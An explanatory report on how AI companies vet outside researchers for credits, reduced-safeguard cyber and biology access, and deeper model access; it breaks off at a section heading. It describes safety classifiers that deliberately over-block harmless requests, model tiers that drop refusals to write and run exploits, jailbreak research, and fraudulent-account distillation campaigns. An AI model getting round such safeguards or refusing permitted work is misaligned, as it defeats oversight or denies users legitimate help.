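# How outside researchers are vetted for access to frontier AI models

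## What kinds of access can outside researchers get, and which require vetting?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to the public, and much outside research needs only an ordinary paid account. Researchers who need more than that have to apply. For example, a security firm may want the model to stop refusing its requests, or an evaluator may want to test a model before its public release. Before giving access, the company vets applicants by checking who they are, what they plan to do and who is accountable for them.

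### Hosted models and their safeguards

Companies host most frontier models. They keep the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, on servers they control, and users send requests over the internet. Someone with a quick question uses a website or an app, but researchers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send thousands of requests with the same settings and collect the answers. The company charges by the amount of text, and API credits are prepaid use of the API.

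A company that hosts its model keeps control of it after granting access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, since users can use the model without having a copy of it. The company can monitor requests, limit their number, change its rules or close the account. It loses these options once someone else has the weights, because that person can retrain the model and pass it on. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta's language model LLaMA, which had been offered to approved researchers, leaked in 2023.

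Safeguards are trained refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and can interrupt it. On Anthropic's Fable models, the newest of which is Fable 5.2, classifiers check every request. They also check anything else the model reads, such as files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can cause a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In the Claude app, a blocked biology request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, and a blocked hacking request goes to Opus 4.8. API customers get no substitute answer unless they have set up a fallback. A researcher running an automated experiment can therefore end up with gaps in the data or some answers from a different model.

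Classifiers also block harmless requests, partly by design. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a "safety margin": a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. A follow-up post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and writing exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw
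- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging

Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block the first two categories entirely and a large fraction of the low-risk one. Vetting matters for high-risk dual use because professionals and criminals both do this work routinely. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier can't reliably determine from the text of a request alone.

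OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differ for a security tester. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw in React, a widely used web software library. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered a version scanner and other defensive tools instead. With the settings for approved defenders, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group under stricter verification, ran the attack on a test service and reported success. These were the arrangements on 7 May 2026, and OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

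Legitimate biology research can also involve dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced on 7 August that a new classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists.

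Safety researchers often want to make a model misbehave. Some look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the safeguards, and to the company this work looks much like an attack. Others want to know what a model could do if it did not refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards on a public model can hide the true limit of its abilities, and that request limits can leave a test with too little data for a statistically significant result. One remedy for the first problem is a "helpful-only" model, a version without the trained refusals.

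### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | What it adds | Usual vetting | What the vetting protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Public models with standard safeguards | An account and payment; an identity or business check for some models and features | Against fake accounts and use from excluded countries |
| Free credits | The same models at no charge | An application describing the team and the research | The company's budget |
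| Reduced-safeguard access | Fewer refusals and blocks for approved work | Identity, a description of the work, and at higher levels proof of professional standing | Against misuse |
| Restricted or unreleased models | Models that the public cannot use, or cannot use yet | Approval or selection by the company, sometimes with a government involved | Against misuse and leaks |
| Deeper technical access | Fine-tuning, internal activations, weights | Individual agreements, often with confidentiality terms | Trade secrets and the weights themselves, and against misuse |

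Ordinary paid use requires no research application, but it sometimes involves checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that certain models and features may require a government-issued identity document, business records or both. Verification is only "one part of access eligibility", and a product may also need separate approval.

Free credits lower the price of using a model but don't expand access. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a grant of $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The grant covers only standard public models and gives no exemption from the company's Usage Policy, so a grant holder who studies jailbreaks can still face enforcement. Researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption through that employee. OpenAI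 also offers up to $1,000 in credits, only for publicly available models.

Reduced-safeguard access lets people use a model for approved work with some of its refusals and filters relaxed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers, which range from defensive work to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI tells approved Daybreak users to still expect some blocks and refusals.

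Access to restricted models overlaps with reduced-safeguard access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. An applicant for a "restricted model" may therefore be asking for a publicly available model with filters removed. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very limited number of partners who test them before release, and the free-credit programme does not provide access to them.

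Deeper technical access lets a researcher look inside the model or change it. Charnock and colleagues use three levels:

- Black-box access means sending requests and reading the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text.
- White-box access is full access, including the activations (the internal signals as the model processes a request), the gradients (which show how changes to the weights would alter the output) and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further on new data.

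The terms for different kinds of access are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models in a separate "outside-the-box" category, together with training data and source code. An applicant who asks for "white-box access" should therefore list the specific items requested.

Very few outsiders get this level of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often have only black-box access through an API, and developers decide what they get. Fine-tuning is the type of deeper access most likely to be sold to the general public, but availability varies. Anthropic, for example, does not offer it through its own API and points researchers to a preview on Amazon's cloud service.

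### What vetting is for

Companies vet applicants for at least five reasons, and the reasons call for different checks.

The simplest kind of vetting decides who gets free credits. Anthropic receives thousands of applications for them each month and selects the topics it considers high priority. This doesn't keep dangerous people away from the model, since a rejected applicant can buy credits the same day, as Anthropic suggests on its help page.

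In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A single prompt in such a campaign can look harmless, but the campaign becomes detectable when coordinated accounts send the same kind of prompt tens of thousands of times. The fraud also affected researchers, because Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes, two of the routes that fraudsters used most.

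Sanctions, export law and the companies' own regional rules restrict access based on where an applicant is and, sometimes, on nationality or ownership. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, even if the applicant has a good research plan.

Most people think of vetting as a way to limit misuse. That requires judging an applicant's intent and authority, and an identity document is weak evidence of either. But the document does give the company a real person to hold responsible, and it makes it harder for someone who has been banned to return under another name.

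Protecting trade secrets matters most when researchers get deeper technical access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They mostly suggest contractual and technical protections, such as non-disclosure agreements and temporary accounts limited to what the evaluator needs. Checking an applicant's character is not enough, because even an honest researcher with excellent credentials could leak a secret by accident.

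A check designed for one purpose can be of little use for another, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic had picked the Mythos 5 partners because it trusted them to do defensive security work, which didn't help it establish their employees' nationalities. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that required the company, with immediate effect, to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, including the trusted partners. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

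An ordinary identity check would have closed only part of the gap. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the purposes of its check as preventing abuse, enforcing the usage policies and complying with legal obligations. Besides passports, the company accepts driver's licences, which usually do not show the holder's nationality.

### History: from GPT-2 to structured access

The arrangements in this part are no longer in force, but today's programmes grew out of them.

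In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation or automated abuse. It published four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (weights) in February to 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that these terms took extensive negotiation. The paper found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct misuse there, and cautioned that well-resourced groups such as state actors are harder to observe. A group of students also built and published a similar model, which limited what OpenAI could achieve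 by holding GPT-2 back.

OpenAI replaced staged release with hosting in June 2020, when it launched an API for GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. It did not release the weights, and it admitted only approved customers and uses. One reason it gave was that it could respond to misuse more easily this way, whereas nobody can adjust access to a model after publishing it. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live, which covered who the end users were and how the developer would deal with misuse. A separate academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. It accepted very few, and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

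OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021 and let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). The main obstacle for academics then became cost. OpenAI's current researcher programme subsidises the use of models already on sale.

In 2022, Shevlane named this kind of arrangement "structured access" and developed a theory of it. The developer controls both how people use a model and whether they can modify or copy it, since a user who can retrain a model can also remove its restrictions. GPT-3 qualified, but GPT-2 did not, because its users received the weights and its smaller versions were worse at all tasks, not just the risky ones. Shevlane also suggested access tiers for different types of user and deeper access for approved researchers who agree not to share what they learn about the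 model's design.

The tiers now exist under product names such as Daybreak. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had proposed much the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with filters for most users and a login for trusted researchers who need the blocked capabilities. Shevlane recognised that structured access concentrates power in the developer, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets which kind of access. But the companies still make most of these decisions, although Anthropic now reviews applications for the highest tier of its cybersecurity programme with the US government.

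## What must researchers submit to get free credits?

Most free-credit programmes ask for an affiliation with a university or research organisation and a short description of the project. In their public rules and application pages, none of the companies below asks credit applicants for a CV, a supervisor's letter or proof of ethics approval. Larger grants come with more conditions. Anthropic's science programme awards up to $50,000, and the company screens every application for biosecurity risks. It describes no such check for its $1,000 safety grants.

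### Grants for AI safety research

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, the risks of AI and its effects on society. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have an active affiliation with an academic institution or another research organisation. Nonprofits can also apply, but only for research, not for help running the organisation. All applicants must be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The company is especially interested in researchers with few financial and institutional resources, but someone with no institution does not meet the affiliation rule.

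Applicants create an account on SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside platform, and fill in the form there. The form covers their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products to study it, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. OpenAI may also want the organisation ID of the applicant's API account. One applicant, who posted *Research Access Program* on OpenAI's community forum, had to resubmit the form to add it.

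An older form that OpenAI has since replaced, also called *Researcher Access Program Application*, had more detailed questions:

- the research area and the models the applicant wanted to use
- the research questions, any hypotheses, a brief research design and how the API would support the work
- the expected timeline and budget
- the number of people who needed technical access
- past research that OpenAI should read, "if applicable"

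This is still a sensible list to prepare, because OpenAI continues to judge whether a proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities. Those priorities differ slightly between OpenAI's pages. The entry page and the application portal both list alignment, fairness, societal impact and misuse. The entry page adds topics including human-AI interaction and economic impacts, while the portal adds interpretability (how models work internally) and robustness. On the portal, OpenAI also welcomes suggestions for other areas, so a topic missing from one list may still be in scope.

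OpenAI also confirms that the applicant and the institution are legitimate, "to prevent potential fraud", but does not explain how. It mentions no separate review of whether the research could be dangerous. The approval covers only the account and affiliation named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university can't transfer the credits and must apply again from the new one. Anyone who wants a further grant also submits a new application, with details of the progress so far.

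Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has a narrower subject, AI safety and alignment, and looser rules about who can apply. Anthropic asks for "details about your team and research topic" and doesn't list institutional affiliation as a requirement. Applicants must be in a country where Claude is available. Grants can exceed the standard $1,000 in "rare special cases". Anthropic may reject an application for any reason and does not give individual explanations.

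A research programme with many members applies once, through a single account. If Anthropic approves the application, the programme distributes the credits among its researchers and can add or remove people. Anthropic therefore may not vet everyone who uses the credits.

Before it revised the programme in July 2024, Anthropic asked for more information about the individual. Applicants emailed their institution, their role, two or three sentences about their research plan and links to their most relevant alignment research. Anthropic also asked for their LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles if they had them, so the links together provided much the same information as a CV and a publication list.

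### AI for Science

Anthropic's largest credit programme is for researchers who use Claude in scientific work, rather than those who study the model. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum to $50,000 in credits per project and extended the programme, which had mostly supported biology, to other sciences. The help page had previously listed a maximum of $20,000 over six months.

Anthropic's official rules of 25 August 2026 set these conditions for applicants:

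- Individuals must be at least 18, or older where the age of majority is higher.
- People with an employer, university or other research institution must have obtained any consent they need from it.
- Legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria cannot apply. The same goes for residents of Crimea and of the Russian-controlled Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics".
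- Anyone barred under sanctions or export controls is also ineligible.
- Anthropic's employees and their immediate families cannot take part.

To meet the consent rule, applicants "represent and warrant" that they have permission. The rules do not require a letter from the institution confirming this. The country list is based on legal residence and does not mention nationality.

It has become less clear whether an applicant needs an institution. In July 2026 the help page described the programme as one for researchers "attached to research institutions", and Anthropic counted that attachment as part of a project's scientific merit. The August announcement stated that "any researcher is eligible to apply". The rules of the same week fit the broader version, since they ask for an employer's consent only from people who have an employer or affiliation. An independent researcher can therefore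 apply, but may still score lower if reviewers continue to use the July criteria. Those criteria were:

- scientific merit, including the team's credentials in both its own subject and AI
- potential impact
- technical feasibility, meaning how much Claude would help with the task
- biosecurity, meaning whether the research could enable harmful applications

The rules keep the biosecurity assessment for applications in general, not only those in biology. No other check in these credit programmes explicitly covers the harm a project could do. The rules do not mention approval from a biosafety committee or any other outside document. If reviewers rely on the application alone, they can more easily stop an honest scientist with an alarming topic than a dishonest one who describes a harmless project. A mistake here matters less than in a programme that relaxes safeguards, because the credits normally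 give access to the same filtered models that anyone can pay to use.

Selected applicants have five business days to answer Anthropic's first message, or they may lose their place. Anthropic may then require them to sign an affidavit that they comply with the rules, and a publicity and liability release, within 14 days. Each member of a team may have to sign. Grant holders also take part in surveys and interviews, and they let Anthropic use their names, biographies and photographs in its promotion. A researcher whose university restricts endorsements should check the promotion condition before applying.

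### Free subscriptions for research groups

Anthropic and OpenAI also give scientists free subscriptions, which have stricter rules about academic rank than the credit grants do.

To get Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a principal investigator (the person who leads a research group) or someone in an equivalent position must confirm their institutional affiliation and briefly describe the group's research. The institution must be an accredited university or a nonprofit research institute, and the group must work in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering or a related field. Companies, including contract research firms, are not eligible.

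A verified PI can have up to 25 seats for 12 months. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage, cost $15 a month. Anthropic also adds $20 a month in API credits for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 for the whole group.

In *Claude Team for Scientists*, IT staff at the University of Maryland's engineering school tell principal investigators to apply with their university email address. They also advise that a lab with corporate sponsors can qualify, because eligibility depends on the institution's status, not on the source of the lab's funding.

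Once Anthropic has verified a lab's principal investigator (PI), the PI adds postdocs, students and other researchers, in effect vouching for them. Under terms that took effect on 27 August 2026, Anthropic can end the discount immediately and suspend the account if a PI adds ineligible people to get more discounted seats. The terms also limit each lab to one plan and require a valid payment method, even though a group with only standard seats pays nothing.

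Applicants to OpenAI's equivalent programme must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution, under the rules of 23 November 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The same rules require them to have published research in the past three years in one of the programme's fields, which cover the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science and engineering. Successful applicants get three free ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for themselves and two for academic collaborators. When OpenAI launched the programme in July, it accepted only degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

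As of 27 August, researchers had to sign in with their university email and confirm their affiliation through SheerID, a verification service, according to a notice the University of Oklahoma (2026) sent to its staff that day. They also had to provide a brief description of how they would use ChatGPT and a paper from the past three years that listed them as an author. The paper had to be on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, where scientists post work that journals may not have reviewed yet. The November rules require published research but don't name particular websites.

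Meeting all these conditions did not guarantee a seat. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications requesting up to 65,000 seats, but initially had only 10,000 to give. It planned to choose among eligible applicants by lottery.

### Google and Microsoft

Google offers API credits and higher request limits through its Gemini Academic Program. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* limits eligibility to PhD students and to faculty members, researchers and people in equivalent positions at academic institutions or academic research organisations. Its eligibility wording was the same in October 2025 and June 2026. Google is particularly interested in topics such as evaluations, scientific discovery and robotics, but accepts proposals from other fields. It does not publish the size of the grants and can withdraw credits at its discretion.

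Google Cloud, the company's rented computing service, has a separate credit programme with more specific requirements. The *Application guidelines* require a research proposal, a cost estimate from Google's pricing calculator and a billing account. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers can get up to $5,000 once, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year. Master's students are not eligible, and only one person can apply for each proposal.

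The grants website Granted AI has posted what appears to be text from the Google Cloud form, though it may not be the latest version. The proposal must cover the research problem, the Google tools, the timeline, and the key milestones and outcomes in no more than 250 words. The form also has a field for a link to the faculty directory and an optional field for a Google Scholar profile.

Microsoft no longer publishes comparable requirements. Its earlier programme, described in Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, gave academics access to models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, through calls for proposals. Applicants to the 2023 call needed a full-time faculty member as principal investigator, a one- to two-page proposal summary and an Azure subscription through a university email address, according to Microsoft Research's *How to apply*. The project also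 had to fit the approved uses of the Azure OpenAI service.

A successor called Agentic AI Research and Innovation has since taken over. Microsoft Research lists 12 projects under it, each pairing a university researcher with a Microsoft one, but gives no way for others to apply. A researcher who wants to join would probably have to find a collaborator at Microsoft first.

### Which documents each programme requires

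In this table, "not mentioned" means that the item does not appear on the company's public pages. An application form could still include a question about it.

| Programme | Research plan | CV | Publications | Supervisor's letter | Ethics approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned (optional on the older form) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
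| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Required, as details of the topic | Not mentioned, but team details required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Required | Not mentioned, but team credentials count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; applicants attest to consent | Not mentioned; Anthropic does its own biosecurity assessment |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Required, as a brief description | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
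| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Required, as a brief description of use | Not mentioned | Required: research from the past three years | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gemini Academic Program | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google Cloud research credits | Required, with a cost estimate | Not mentioned | Optional Google Scholar link, according to Granted AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

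OpenAI asks for much more when it gives researchers cash. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered up to $1 million per project. Applicants had to submit a proposal of up to three pages, a timeline, a justified budget, short CVs or biographies and a disclosure of conflicts of interest. Research involving minors, sensitive information or vulnerable groups also needed an ethics statement.

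Access to company data also requires more explanation. For its Economic Research Exchange, which can let outside economists work with its usage data, OpenAI asks for a proposal of up to three pages, the team's relevant experience and a description of how the design would protect privacy. It may also give the person who would do the analysis a technical screening. Unlike the credit programme, the Exchange accepts "independent" as an affiliation. The credit forms are probably short because the sums are small and there are thousands of applications, and a full grant review could cost more than a $1,000 award.

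### Credits do not relax the safeguards

Credits are of limited use for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because the safeguards and usage policy normally still apply. OpenAI includes red-teaming among the topics it wants to support, but grant holders must still follow its usage policies. If OpenAI suspends an account over such research, the researcher can appeal through the help centre. The credit programmes do not address legal protection for this kind of work.

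Anthropic acts when an organisation's requests reach its "violation rate thresholds". Because it measures the rate across the whole organisation and advises research programmes to share one account, one member's jailbreak tests could put everyone's access at risk. A group that does both red-teaming and ordinary research should raise this with Anthropic before putting both on the same account.

Anthropic points red-teamers to two other routes. One is the exemption, for which an Anthropic employee who already collaborates on the research starts an internal approval process. If it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account accordingly. Anthropic lists no required documents for this route, and an outsider cannot start the process without such an employee.

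The other route is the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards people for this kind of research and has its own application. Anthropic recommends it to researchers who focus on jailbreaking. Researchers who do other kinds of red-teaming and have no collaborator at the company may find that neither route fits.

AI for Science also gives no exemption from the usage policy. But in a July 2026 call for rare-disease projects, open to early-stage biotech companies as well as academics, Anthropic wrote that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions" from those classifiers. It did not specify what an applicant would have to prove. When it expanded the main programme a month later, researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus-class models.

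## What must security researchers prove to get fewer refusals?

Free credits leave a model's safeguards in place, so security researchers who want fewer refusals have to apply separately to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak. Both programmes admit individuals for defensive work, based mainly on an identity check. For offensive work, such as penetration testing, both accept applications only from organisations, and Anthropic also asks for evidence of professional standing. Anthropic introduced its current tiers on 6 October 2026. The OpenAI rules described here are as of early December.

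### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first promised the programme in April 2026. It had just given Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about a dozen launch partners and over 40 other organisations. The company planned to test new safeguards on a weaker public model. It wrote in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that security professionals whose work these safeguards affected would be able to apply for verification.

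The first version of the programme had a single level of access and covered four Opus and Sonnet models. Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying under those rules on 26 September, after a classifier interrupted one of his coding sessions that day.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three current tiers. Developers still don't need to apply if they only want to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts.

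| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
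| User limit | None by default for organisations; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Account needed | Any paid plan or the API | Enterprise plan or the API | Enterprise plan or the API |
| Evidence of expertise | None listed | Depends on the type of applicant | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, so an approved individual can use the same model as a large security company, although with stricter safeguards. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a researcher who also works on biology is still subject to the biology filters.

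### Defense Access

Individuals who apply to Anthropic for Defense Access need a valid physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. They also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic does not list certifications, publications or past discoveries among the requirements.

An organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number, along with details of the person applying. An owner or administrator of the account has to submit the application, preferably from an email address on the organisation's domain. Approval covers only the account that applied, so an organisation's Claude approval does not extend to its API account, which Anthropic treats as a separate organisation.

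The organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is the code a program sends with each request to identify the account. Someone who stole a key could use the relaxed model in an approved researcher's name, and frequent replacement limits how long that can last.

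On 15 December 2026 Anthropic will tighten both conditions. Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication, meaning a login that a fake website can't capture and reuse, such as one that uses a physical security key. Anthropic will also stop allowing static or long-lived API keys, so labs whose scripts use them will have to change those scripts before that date. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a server proves its identity and receives a temporary credential.

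Everyone in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Researchers who handle a client's secrets or unpublished vulnerabilities should therefore check their confidentiality agreements before applying.

### Evidence for Red Team Access

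Red Team Access requires more controls. Besides phishing-resistant authentication, the organisation must attest that it uses company-domain accounts and devices it controls, restricts outbound network connections and runs background checks. Anthropic gives two different instructions on API keys. Its application checklist for the two upper tiers mentions replacing keys every seven days, but its setup guide requires organisations to turn keys off, which is what applicants should plan for.

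The evidence of expertise depends on who is applying:

- **A testing firm** needs one proof in its own name. It can be authorised to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or have a recent credit there for finding one. Full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, also counts. So does a testing accreditation such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme or the US government's FedRAMP 3PAO.
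- **A smaller firm without any of these** needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It must also supply a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- **An in-house red team**, which tests its own employer's systems, needs proof of the employer's security programme. This can be the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it shows its expertise through certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or a redacted internal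 test report.
- **A government red team** meets the same conditions as an in-house team, except for the proof of a security programme.

Operators of critical infrastructure can use a security obligation in their sector as proof of their security programme, but must also provide their sector registry listing. Anthropic wants outside testing firms to submit their own applications, so the companies that hire them can't apply for them. Meeting one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

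Anthropic gives OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester as examples of certifications, which individuals earn by passing exams. An in-house team can use public work or a test report instead. Certifications are compulsory for smaller firms, so a firm with one certified tester and an excellent client reference doesn't meet the published standard.

A certification is better evidence of skill than of intent, since a criminal can pass a technical exam. It still helps with vetting because it belongs to a named person and the issuer can confirm it. A CVE credit is closer to evidence of good conduct, because it usually means that someone reported a flaw so that others could fix it. But Anthropic specifies no minimum severity or number of credits. A new firm could meet the standard with one recent credit, while an older firm without one needs four separate items.

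Approval doesn't cover everyone in the organisation. For the two upper tiers, administrators can add only people on the team named in the application. In the API console, every administrator also counts towards the user limit, and if the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until the total is back within it.

### Specialized Access and the US government

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic directs most operators of these systems to Defense Access, and running one is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it is authorised to test this kind of system and explain which activities it cannot carry out with Red Team Access. It must also attest that it has all the controls required for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on, which puts staff logins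 under the organisation's central control, and managed devices with malware protection.

Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government. In its instructions to applicants, it doesn't name the agencies involved, explain what they check or say whether they can veto an application. A foreign company therefore can't tell from the instructions how much its nationality or ownership will count.

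Existing members of Project Glasswing, organisations that Anthropic had selected since April, did not have to start from this list. They move to Specialized Access under the October arrangements.

### How OpenAI's programme became Daybreak

OpenAI started with an identity check in February 2026. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had monitors that could restrict accounts for suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain access to the model by joining a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verified their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

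By 14 April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers, the top ones giving access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued for "clear, objective criteria" such as strong identity verification, and for automating the decisions over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that individuals had to submit a photo of a government ID, which was processed by an outside company called Persona.

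In May OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would also need phishing-resistant logins from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that they had them. On 10 August it introduced Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and vulnerability research. At the time, it described both tiers as available to "approved individuals and organizations".

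OpenAI now limits Red to approved business and enterprise organisations. Some individuals have access as an exception, but others cannot apply. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Assessing this requires much more judgement than the objective criteria OpenAI argued for in April.

### Which models each Daybreak tier opens

The tiers do not apply to every model in the same way.

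| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in an organisation that also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
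| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Organisations that already have GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using it for now, but OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

An individual with Blue therefore doesn't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general models and has to go back to GPT-6 Sol or an older model for that. Even on the models it covers, Blue makes little difference to offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests in a test designed around advanced offensive tasks, such as exploit development. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response,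 but a researcher who mainly writes exploits probably needs Red.

Approval does not take effect by itself in either tier. An organisation's administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, normally have to switch it on before making a request.

### Getting into Daybreak

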